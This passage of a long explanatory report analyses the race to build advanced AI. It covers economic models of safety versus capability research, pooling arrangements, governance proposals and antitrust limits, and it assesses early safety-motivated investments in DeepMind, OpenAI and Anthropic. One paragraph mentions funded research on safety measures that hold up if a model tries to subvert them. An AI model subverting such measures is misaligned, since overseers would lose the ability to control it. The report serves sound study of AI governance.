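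The estimate supports the sharing explanation, but it measures spending rather than speed. Members may have learned just as much for less money. They also chose to join, and may have cut spending for other reasons. An AI developer has a stronger reason than a 1980s chipmaker to put the savings into more research. Suppose that each of the three developers in the loan example uses 10 of its 50 research units on the same experiments. Running those experiments once for all three frees 20 units. If the developers split these equally and keep them in capability research, all three arrive in 17.3 months instead of 18 under Gan's arrival formula. If they give the 20 units to customers, their arrival time doesn't change.

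### Pooling the illustrative loan

A lender can pool safety research without pooling capability research. Suppose each of the three developers takes the illustrative loan, borrowing a total of 15 units for safety research and 15 for capability research. The next table uses Gan's formulas for arrival and safety learning. It assumes that pooled work has no duplication, that every member can use all of it, and that each developer keeps using its own 5 safety units.

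| Arrangement | Arrival (months) | Safety knowledge on arrival (months of baseline learning) |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate loans, with findings kept private | 17.5 | 21.1 |
| The 15 safety units go to a joint laboratory | 17.5 | 26.2 |
| All 30 units go to joint research | 16.6 | 24.8 |

The joint safety laboratory adds five months' worth of knowledge without speeding up any developer. Pooling the capability units as well loses some of that gain and brings arrival almost a month closer. The gain still depends on the developers maintaining their own safety work.

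### A matchmaker that charges for added speed

Developers might refuse to leave capability research out of the pool, since they stand to gain most from sharing it. An unreviewed online draft, *Self-Funded Pigovian Matchmaker as a Mechanism for De-Escalating the AGI Race*, proposes letting them share it but charging them a Pigovian tax, which is equal to the harm an activity does to others. The draft builds on a model by the finance researcher David Tan.

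Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, imagines two players deciding whether to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability q the system is safe and has a value V, of which the follower gets a share f. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each player D. Their expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − f)qV − (1 − q)D − I

follower: fqV − (1 − q)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − q)D, is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better when V exceeds I/((1 − 2f)q). But the leader expects to gain from deploying only when V exceeds (I + (1 − q)D)/((1 − f)q). Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, because players in it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

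If I = 1, q = 80%, f = 0 and D = 20, players race to deploy once V reaches 1.25, although deployment is worthwhile only if V is at least 6.25. Doubling D raises the threshold for worthwhile deployment to 11.25 but doesn't change the threshold for racing, so a worse catastrophe does not deter anyone in this model.

That conclusion depends on what a player expects to happen if it waits. Tan compares leading with following a rival who deploys when the player would have, with the same chance of disaster. If one player's waiting led the other to wait too, both would delay the loss, and D would no longer cancel out.

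In the draft, a matchmaker that does not compete with developers finds those whose chips, data or discoveries would be useful to each other, handles their contracts and checks that both sides keep them. The draft's premise is that developers rarely make such deals alone because these tasks cost too much. A deal makes both developers more valuable, so they deploy sooner and safety research has less time. The matchmaker charges them a fee equal to the resulting increase in expected harm and spends the money on safety research.

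Tan's formula for safety learning shows how large the fee might be. After τ months of safety research, the chance that the system is unsafe is e^(−λτ), where λ is the learning rate. If λ is 5% a month, this chance is 30.1% after 24 months. A deal that brings deployment forward by half a month raises it to 30.9%. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the added expected harm is about $76 billion, nearly as much as Anthropic raised in its IPO.

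The draft assumes that developers gain far more from a deal than they pay in fees. With losses on this scale, many deals would not meet that condition. Those deals should not go ahead, because they would do more harm than good, but without them the matchmaker would collect little money for safety. If it lowered its fee to keep deals coming, it would be subsidising the race.

Two developers who have met through the matchmaker could also make their next deal privately. The matchmaker can deter this by threatening to exclude them from later deals. Suppose a developer would save $2 billion by avoiding one fee but expects to gain $5 billion a year, after fees, from future deals. At a 10% discount rate, those deals are worth $50 billion, so the developer would lose far more from exclusion than it would save. But the threat wouldn't deter a developer that expects to win the race before it would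 make another deal.

If the scheme works, its fund speeds up safety learning until deployment is safe enough to eliminate the suicide region. That requires a very high level of safety, with q reaching about 99.4% when I = 1, D = 20 and the follower gets a tenth of the market. If the winner takes the whole market, the region never fully disappears, as the draft acknowledges.

Some work that the fund pays for as safety research may also speed up capability research. The draft's most useful result is that if this leakage is large enough, the fund can't reach its safety target before the leading developer deploys, however much it grows. In the stricter version of the calculation, growth eventually does harm even if the leakage is small. Quadrupling the scheme only halves the time the fund needs, because safety knowledge has to build up over time, but leaked findings raise the leader's speed in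 proportion to the scheme's size. The next table shows this pattern with invented numbers.

| Size of the scheme, compared with its start | Months until the fund reaches its safety target | Months until the leader deploys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 36 |
| 4 | 24 | 29 |
| 16 | 12 | 15 |
| 64 | 6 | 5 |

The scheme succeeds at the two middle sizes but fails at smaller or larger ones. The draft's remedy is to fund only projects whose results correlate weakly with general capability, using the method of Ren and colleagues. But according to the draft, there is no agreed way to apply this test to interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. A donor considering such a fund should therefore have a list of suitable projects before raising much money.

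### What makes restraint last

Charging for speed still lets developers pay to go faster. A consortium that wants to limit speed directly has to stop its members from exceeding the limit. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990), the standard study of how groups do this, compares communities that shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation water for generations with others that failed to. The lasting arrangements had clear boundaries and rules that suited local conditions. Users helped set the rules, and monitors answered to the users. Penalties started small and rose with repeated breaches, and members could settle disputes cheaply. Governments let users organise, and larger systems were built from smaller ones.

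One of her cases is the Swiss village of Törbel. A rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Neighbours could easily check this, since they could see how much hay a family had. The official who fined offenders kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to look for them.

Swiss villagers expected to need their shared pasture for life, but an AI developer may hope to win the race once and never need its rivals again. Small penalties that rise with each breach also suit mistakes that people can correct, whereas a breach by an AI developer could cause a catastrophe that no one can undo.

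The consortium has to include every serious developer, because in Gan's model one developer's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule does. It also has to count all the compute its members use. If a member may use 50 units for research in a shared data centre and rents another 20 elsewhere, its real limit is 70. The consortium also needs a cap low enough to restrict what members would otherwise do, a way to check that they comply, and penalties that members would actually impose.

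*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, shows how checks and penalties depend on each other. In the model, two firms can stay level with safety research ("pacing") because each threatens to race if the other speeds up. As an invented example, suppose racing raises a firm's profit by 2% a month, a rival's racing lowers it by 1%, and safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm. Once the leading firm is ahead of safety research, the probability of a disaster is the same each month.

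If that probability is below 0.5%, the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing, because either does better by racing. Between 0.5% and 1%, they may settle into racing or pacing, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 1%, constant racing by both firms cannot last, because a firm that is ahead would gain by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that always races. Greater danger makes restraint easier here, unlike in Tan's model, because each firm can see what the other does and respond.

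Secrecy weakens this threat because a firm that develops a system internally can build up a lead before its rival finds out. With the numbers above, a discount rate of 3% a month and a monthly risk of 0.6%, the paper's equations imply that pacing can last only if rivals learn of each other's progress within about nine months. If the monthly risk is 0.9%, the limit rises to about five years. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a use for outside evaluators who work inside a developer and report on unreleased systems.

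Resuming the race is a poor way to punish a member that cheats, because it exposes everyone else to the danger the agreement was meant to avoid. A consortium that owns the compute has a better option, since it can switch off the machines that the cheating member uses. This works only if that member can't rent other machines and the remaining members don't depend on the ones being switched off.

### Paying a rival to leave the race

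A leader could also try to persuade the others to stop. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states racing toward a breakthrough in AI. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that gave up nuclear weapons got help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries can build such weapons, and nine have done so.

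In the proposed deal, the laggard stops its research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, both go back to racing.

Cash could not replace shared knowledge in this deal. A laggard that got a single large payment could keep it and continue to race. If the leader paid in instalments, it would eventually be so far ahead that it had no reason to keep paying, and a laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to return to the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. Leased compute looks more like cash in this respect, because the leader can end the lease, and a laggard that had really stopped its research would be too far behind to threaten a return to the race.

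Whether the deal holds may depend on how far the laggard is behind. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race because it might still win. If it is three or more behind, the leader sees little threat and stops sharing. Both keep the deal only when the gap is two. With other parameter values, the deal holds either at any sufficiently large gap or at none.

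Even a successful deal does not slow the leader's research. It lowers the risk because the laggard no longer causes accidents of its own. This gives a lender a reason to support merging efforts rather than adding more of them, but a separate rule would have to govern the remaining developer's speed.

### Applying the conditions to three proposals

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025), published by an Oxford research group, proposes that countries other than the United States and China pool their compute, researchers and data to build frontier models. Abecassis and colleagues call these countries "bridge powers". Members would share a few central facilities and contribute money, machines or staff in return for rights to use the models. Abecassis and colleagues argue that no member could afford to do this alone, and that relying on American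 or Chinese systems would expose members to data theft or a cut in service.

The blueprint's figures are already out of date. It projected that the leading compute cluster of 2028 would cost $20.6 billion, but the chips alone in Anthropic's June 2026 deal cost about $35 billion. It also estimated that the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about 7% of the American total. Colossus 1 has almost three times as many chips.

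The partnership would slow the race if its members gave up national projects that would otherwise have reached the frontier. According to the blueprint, such projects would fall short, so the partnership is more likely to add a competitor, which increases the danger in most of the models discussed earlier. The blueprint commits the partnership to responsible development and includes the hope that competition for researchers will spread good practice. But it sets no limit on speed, and the partnership would rely on American chips.

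*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note that the research group Forethought describes as work in progress, goes much further. It proposes a joint project between the United States, which would hold 52% of the votes, and eight other founding countries, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. Every founding member could shut down its data centres with a kill switch. Other countries that stopped frontier training would get cheap access to the models and a share of the equity, while those that did not would lose AI-related trade.

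The project would also pay for training runs three to ten times as large as anyone would otherwise attempt. The author accepts that this would speed up AI development, but considers the ability to stop and start worth it. If research compute rose by the same factors, the 18-month takeoff period would shrink to 12.5 or 7.9 months under Gan's formula. The project would then have to pause for about five to ten months just to offset the speedup. Its members could vote to pause, but the plan doesn't require them to.

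The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the only one of the three that exists. The president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. As Gan describes it, each company agrees to set up internal controls on its models and a team to check them, appoint an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties.

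| Condition | Abecassis and colleagues | Forethought | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers all serious developers | No, leaves out the US and China | Partly, with incentives for outsiders | No, American companies only |
| Closes off outside compute | No | Bans frontier training elsewhere | No |
| Caps speed | No | Allows a pause but sets no cap | No |
| Penalties | None | Kill switches and loss of trade | None |

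Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because audits don't change what a developer gains by arriving earlier. Safer conditions may even encourage developers to hurry. In his model, if the accord led every developer to raise safety's share of compute from 5% to 25%, they would raise capability research from 50% to 75%. If audits instead made safety research 25% more productive, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if developers kept the same pace, but they would speed up, so it would fall only to 66%.

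This follows almost directly from Gan's assumptions that developers choose their speed freely and that audits affect only safety. In practice, an auditor who found a serious fault might delay a release. Audits could also make a later agreement on speed easier to enforce, by shortening the time a developer can hide its progress from rivals. But the accord does not require companies to publish audit results, so rivals may learn nothing from the audits.

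Nvidia's signature matters because Nvidia, as the main chip supplier, could refuse to supply a developer that broke a common rule. The accord doesn't call for it to do so, and Nvidia would lose sales if it did.

### Limits from competition law

Competition law treats a joint laboratory differently from an agreement to slow research. In the United States, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh a research venture's benefits against its harm to competition, instead of condemning it outright. Members who notify the government are also liable only for actual damages if they lose a lawsuit, not the usual triple damages. But the Act does not protect an agreement that restricts members' research outside the venture, unless they need the restriction to keep the venture's secrets. Its protections therefore fit a shared safety laboratory well, but not a cap on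 each member's own capability research.

In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Developers who agreed to delay a dangerous system would have a much better motive, but customers would still wait longer for better products. Gan would separate standards for safety and pace from agreements on prices or output, though he does not claim that his model proves an antitrust exemption harmless. He also cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that the accord's regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns.

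Lenders face a similar legal limit on cooperation. Banks routinely agree on common terms when they make a loan together. An agreement among rival lenders to refuse loans to every developer that rejects certain conditions looks more like a boycott, and lawyers would need to examine it before anyone signed.

If a government imposes a common rule, companies that follow it are not conspiring. Until then, a lender can publish its own safety conditions and let other lenders decide independently whether to copy them. A borrower could still find a lender with easier terms, but the published conditions would at least give regulators a tested draft of a common rule.

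## Judging past investments made for safety

A few early funders backed AI developers because they were worried about the dangers of AI, though no published commercial deal makes funding conditional on safety. Three of these cases are old enough to judge: Jaan Tallinn's investment in DeepMind, Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, and the first investments in Anthropic.

A developer can greatly affect the race even if no single funder of that developer makes much difference. Much of the argument about these cases treats the developer's effect as the funder's. For example, a critic shows that OpenAI sped up the race and concludes that a grant to OpenAI did too, or a defender points to good safety research at Anthropic and credits its first investors. Judging a funder requires knowing how much of the developer's budget the money covered, what rights came with it, how the funder used those rights,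 and who else would have provided the money.

### Tallinn and DeepMind

Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who made his fortune from Skype. He came to see AI as a threat to humanity after a long conversation in 2009 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety research group. He told Semafor that he invested in AI companies to "displace money that doesn't care" (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, 2023). He has also said that he wanted a voice in these companies and kept his stakes small to avoid speeding them up.

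DeepMind started in London in 2010. Tallinn's fund stayed out of the first funding round, joined the second and third, and ended up with only about 1% of the company. Others, including the investor Peter Thiel, were already backing DeepMind, so somebody else would probably have bought that 1%. Tallinn's money therefore had almost no effect on the speed of AI development, whatever DeepMind went on to do.

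Tallinn also sat on DeepMind's board, but a start-up's directors don't automatically get a vote in the company that buys it. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's profile *Jaan Tallinn* now lists him as a former investor and director.

DeepMind's founders tried to keep some control after selling the company to Google. According to a book review of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, Mustafa Suleyman was the most eager of them to make Google accept an ethics and safety board. The 2026 post *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* says that Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, sold it on conditions that ruled out the kind of military uses Google has now accepted. Google has agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons.

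In August 2026 DeepMind also lost its separate chief executive. Three of its engineers told Fortune that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California (*How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling*, 2026). Google described Hassabis's new role, which covers science and long-term strategy, as an expansion.

A funder who wants to keep its influence after a sale needs a right that binds the buyer and someone outside the buyer's organization who can enforce it.

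### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In March 2017 it recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a nonprofit, in three yearly payments of $10 million. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), OpenAI had asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything, and a seat on OpenAI's board for Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky.

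Open Philanthropy wrote that its case for the grant depended on this partnership rather than on what the money would pay for. Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for more alignment research (work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have much more influence over events than groups that worked only on safety.

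The grant's share of OpenAI's budget is uncertain. Open Philanthropy said it was comfortable with the proportion but gave no figure. The $30 million grant was 3% of the $1 billion OpenAI's founders had announced, but that $1 billion was a total of pledges, so the grant may have been a much larger share of the cash OpenAI had.

Critics objected at once. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, the blogger Ben Hoffman argued that the grant did harm whether or not OpenAI's research led toward superintelligence. If the research did, OpenAI had destroyed the comfortable lead that let DeepMind take its time, and its published results helped other competitors. If it didn't, OpenAI was drawing money and attention away from people working on the real problem. Hoffman noted that the grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to four safety organisations combined, and that Karnofsky's time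 was also scarce.

Commenters replied that DeepMind had never been alone, since Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all had large research groups. One argued that DeepMind's victory over a Korean champion at the board game Go had done far more than OpenAI to start a race in Asia. Another thought that people would take safety more seriously if it came from an organisation that also did excellent capability research.

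Hoffman considered it more likely that OpenAI's work would prove irrelevant to superintelligence. That now looks wrong, but his argument about competition looks stronger than it did in 2017. Remmelt Ellen, who has supported new safety researchers through AI Safety Camp, guesses that a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later without OpenAI. He draws on the journalist Karen Hao's account, in which Google's leaders refused to pool computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT threatened their business.

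Even if Ellen is right about OpenAI, Open Philanthropy's grant may have done little to speed it up. Microsoft's $1 billion investment, which paid for much of the computing behind GPT-3, was a hundred times one year's grant. The grant would have had a large effect only if OpenAI needed it to reach the Microsoft deal, which is unlikely given the founders' pledges.

The benefit is just as hard to establish. Karnofsky later told an interviewer that he did not accept that OpenAI had been a negative force, though he called the question highly debatable. He agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but said the grant was largely about taking part in OpenAI's early decisions. In an online debate in 2023, one defender of the grant said the seat had led OpenAI to put more emphasis on alignment. Another participant cited OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute for safety as a sign that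 the grant had worked, but the safety team reportedly never received that compute.

In November 2023, after Karnofsky had left the board, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left. At the time, one participant in the debate saw a substantial chance that the decision would prove a major blunder and a smaller chance that it would prove one of the best ever made. A board seat gives its holder a vote, but in this case the staff and investors had more power than the board.

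### What "0.001% faster, 5% more focused" would mean

The same debate included the most explicit attempt to weigh the grant's two effects. A critic suggested that the grant could be a net harm even if it sped up the race by only 0.001%. The defender replied that a 0.001% speed-up would be an excellent trade for making OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, but added that the real speed-up was probably much larger.

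With those numbers the defender is plainly right. If dangerous AI was ten years away in 2017, 0.001% of the wait is 53 minutes.

The 5% is less clear, because it could mean 5% more safety work than before or another five percentage points of OpenAI's total work going to safety. If a developer uses 5 of its 100 units of compute for safety, the first would raise that to 5.25 units and the second to 10. For a ten-year race, Gan's formula for safety learning gives a rough idea of how much sooner dangerous AI could arrive before the lost time cancels the added safety knowledge.

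| Meaning of "5% more focused" | Increase in OpenAI's safety learning | Break-even if only OpenAI matters | Break-even with two equal rivals who learn nothing from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% more safety work | 1.2% | About 6 weeks sooner | About 2 weeks sooner |
| Five more percentage points | 20.7% | About 21 months sooner | About 8 months sooner |

The last column is closer to the defender's wording, in which the whole race speeds up but only OpenAI becomes more careful.

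The defender also thought that people who joined OpenAI out of concern for the long-term future had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, though the grant was not why most of them worked there. If the grant was responsible for a tenth of the lower figure, it brought advanced AI forward by 18 days. That is slightly more than the break-even point under the first meaning of "focused" and far less than under the second, so the verdict on the grant depends on which meaning is used.

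The debaters only supposed both numbers, and nobody measured them. To check the 5%, OpenAI would have had to record how many people and how much compute it used for safety before the grant and in each later year. Someone would then have had to separate Karnofsky's influence from that of employees who already wanted more safety work, such as Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. The speed-up can only be estimated, because it depends on what would have happened without the grant. Open Philanthropy could have narrowed the estimate by asking what OpenAI would cut if it had $10 million a year less.

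### The first investors in Anthropic

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they thought OpenAI was not focused enough on safety. Tallinn led the first funding round, which raised $124 million and valued the company at about $1 billion. Moskovitz also took part. FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, paid $500 million for non-voting shares about a year later.

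Tallinn's role does not fit well with his rule of staying small. He told Semafor that he had mixed feelings at the time because Anthropic would focus on safety but would also be another competitor. He argued for giving a board seat to Luke Muehlhauser, a safety specialist at Open Philanthropy whom he trusted, instead of taking one himself. Muehlhauser served for a time and then left.

Tallinn says Anthropic's founders could easily have raised the same amount elsewhere, perhaps at a better price, but did not want venture capitalists' profit motive to shape their early strategy. Ellen at first argued that the company would have struggled to start without Tallinn and Moskovitz, then accepted that venture capitalists could probably have supplied a few hundred million dollars. On this account, money from safety-minded investors did little to speed Anthropic up and may have given the founders some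 freedom.

The investors' reputations may have mattered more to Anthropic than their money. Several participants in the debate believe that many early employees joined because people known for their concern about safety had endorsed the company. Tallinn finds it plausible that this helped recruitment but isn't sure. If it did, venture capital would not have fully replaced these investors, and they bear more responsibility for Anthropic's growth than if they had provided only money that others could have supplied.

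By November 2026 Anthropic could raise about 650 times the amount of that first round in a single share offering. The main dispute is whether its growth made the race safer or faster, and its first product illustrates both sides. Anthropic trained a version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, which Tallinn counts in its favour. But according to the *Book review*, OpenAI released ChatGPT hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product. If the account is correct, Anthropic's presence as a competitor sped up the race even though it had held back its own model. OpenAI had already built ChatGPT, however, so the rumour probably brought the release forward by weeks or months.

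Defenders credit Anthropic with safety techniques such as Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles, and with a voluntary safety policy that it published in 2023, hoping rivals would copy it. Ellen replies that none of the founders' safety advances made up for their speeding up the race, first with GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI and then through competition. For instance, Anthropic offered a model that could read about 75,000 words at once before ChatGPT could, and in 2024 it released an early system that could operate a web browser. Ellen concedes that these were not major advances and that Anthropic has released models less recklessly than OpenAI. He also says his account is not balanced.

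Anthropic's 2023 policy included a promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. The news site Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) that Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts similar behaviour, because the leading team in it takes only as many precautions as its lead allows.

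The change is evidence against the hope that a more careful developer will stay careful whatever its rivals do. It is weaker evidence about the investors' rights, because the promise came two years after the first round. The investors could have asked for a similar commitment in 2021, when their bargaining power was greatest. According to Ellen, by 2026 the board had added directors chosen for their experience in building large technology companies and had no independent safety specialist.

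In 2023, after Anthropic and other developers declined to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause, Tallinn said that "Plan A failed". He still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious developer he had seen, but was not sure anyone should build the kind of AI it was developing. He wanted governments to cap the compute used to train such systems.

### Refusing to invest, and investing to give

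The cryptographer Wei Dai turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first funding round. He did not want to suggest that starting another developer was a good idea or that its leaders were careful enough. A private essay by Amodei had made him doubt that they were. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. He recalls that investors like him would have had no vote, because a pooled vehicle would hold the shares and its manager would control the voting rights.

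One critic of this decision said that Dai's money was too small to matter and that he could have invested and still stated his concerns publicly. Others answered that early money and endorsements are hard to replace, that companies tend to exclude investors who criticise them, and that an investor loses money by supporting rules that hurt the company. Tallinn is a partial counterexample to the last point, since he called for a pause and a cap on compute while holding shares in Anthropic.

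Tallinn's policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on safety. He argues that prominent founders have no trouble raising money without him, that he can give more when he is richer, and that safety work needs more money if AI advances quickly. His shares would also be worth most then, so the policy works as a hedge.

A hypothetical example shows why investing to fund safety can be attractive. Suppose an investor put $10 million into Anthropic at a valuation of $1 billion, and $9 million of that displaced money from other investors, so that Anthropic gained only $1 million it would not otherwise have had. By 2025 Anthropic was planning a round at a valuation of $170 billion. Even if later share issues had halved the investor's stake, it would be worth $850 million, or 850 times the added investment, and all of it could go to safety.

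Timing weakens the case for these investments. Tallinn acknowledges that he cannot easily sell shares in private companies, so the policy works poorly if dangerous AI arrives soon. Anthropic's public offering makes selling easier, but it comes more than five years after the first round, and Gan's model favours early safety work. Meanwhile, grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one channel for Tallinn's giving, rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. He says about half of his giving goes elsewhere.

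An investor also has to stay solvent until the shares pay off. FTX made the largest of these early investments, in Anthropic, and its shares carried no votes. It went bankrupt in November 2022, so the proceeds from the shares went toward repaying its creditors and left no money for safety.

Tallinn accepts one criticism of his policy as fair. Each wealthy person worried about AI may correctly think that their own investment changes little, but if they all reason this way, their combined investments can launch a developer. Ellen thinks they should have agreed not to fund another developer. Tallinn has tried to imagine a world in which he declined to invest, and does not find it obviously better.

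### Paying for safety research outside the developers

The early funders could have given the money to independent researchers instead. MIRI received $3.75 million over three years in October 2017, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017). The $30 million OpenAI grant would have paid for eight such grants. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) said he would have been pleasantly surprised to learn that the money was really paying for a good safety programme that OpenAI could not fund for political reasons. He added that the published explanation would then have been badly misleading.

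Developers have paid for outside research too. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund of just over $10 million. The four companies and several philanthropists, including Tallinn, provided the money. The fund was too small to speed up its recipients' capability research much, but researchers who depend on such money may hesitate to criticise the companies that provide it.

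Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes what a decade of larger grants achieved. Open Philanthropy funded Cybench and LAB-Bench, which testers use to check models for dangerous hacking and biological abilities before release. It also funded early work at Redwood Research on safety measures that still work if a model tries to subvert them. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have since taken up this work. MATS, a training programme, reports that 80% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety and security.

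These results are easier to trace than Karnofsky's influence at OpenAI, because anyone can see who uses a benchmark. But Open Philanthropy wrote the article to attract donors, chose the examples itself, and did not estimate what would have happened without its grants. It did admit that it was slow to recognise how much better the opportunities in technical safety research had become.

Grants for outside research can also help developers move faster. Some MATS participants now work at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and a good test of a model's hacking ability can help a developer improve that ability. But these grants give developers no money and create no competitor, so they have less potential for harm than an investment in a developer. A board seat is worth that extra risk only if the funder can name decisions it expects to change.

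### Records that would let others judge

Open Philanthropy came closer than most funders to leaving a usable record. In 2017 it published its reasons for funding OpenAI and the questions it would ask later, such as whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. It promised informal yearly reviews and a deeper review before any renewal. Such reviews help outsiders only if the funder publishes them, including the disappointing ones.

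Before signing, a funder should write down what it expects would happen without its money, because a developer that later succeeds will look as if it had been easy to fund. For example, it might record a 70% chance that someone else would provide the same amount within six months, and list the likely investors and the terms they would ask for. The funder should also record how much cash the developer has, what other funding it has been pledged, and what it would cut without the money.

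The funder also needs to know, as a baseline, how many people and how much compute the developer uses for safety work, what it already plans to add, and how it decides what counts as safety. The same company-wide figures each year would show any diversion of resources and would have given the "5% more focused" claim a definite meaning.

The most useful record for a board seat is a private log of decisions. Each entry would give the developer's plan, the director's advice, the outcome, and whether the developer would probably have done the same without that advice. The funder could publish the log after a few years, with trade secrets removed. It should include failures, such as a safety proposal that the board rejected or a right that ended when another company bought the developer.

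An account of these investments should also include personal relationships. When Open Philanthropy made the OpenAI grant, Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was then engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who later co-founded Anthropic. Ellen reports that Karnofsky advised Moskovitz to invest in Anthropic. These ties help a reader judge how independent the advice was, though they do not show that either decision was wrong.

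Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says that the organization generally stopped publishing relationship disclosures in August 2017 and removed most of the old ones, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. The OpenAI disclosure is still public. A funder with similar concerns could give the full record to an independent reviewer and publish the reviewer's findings.
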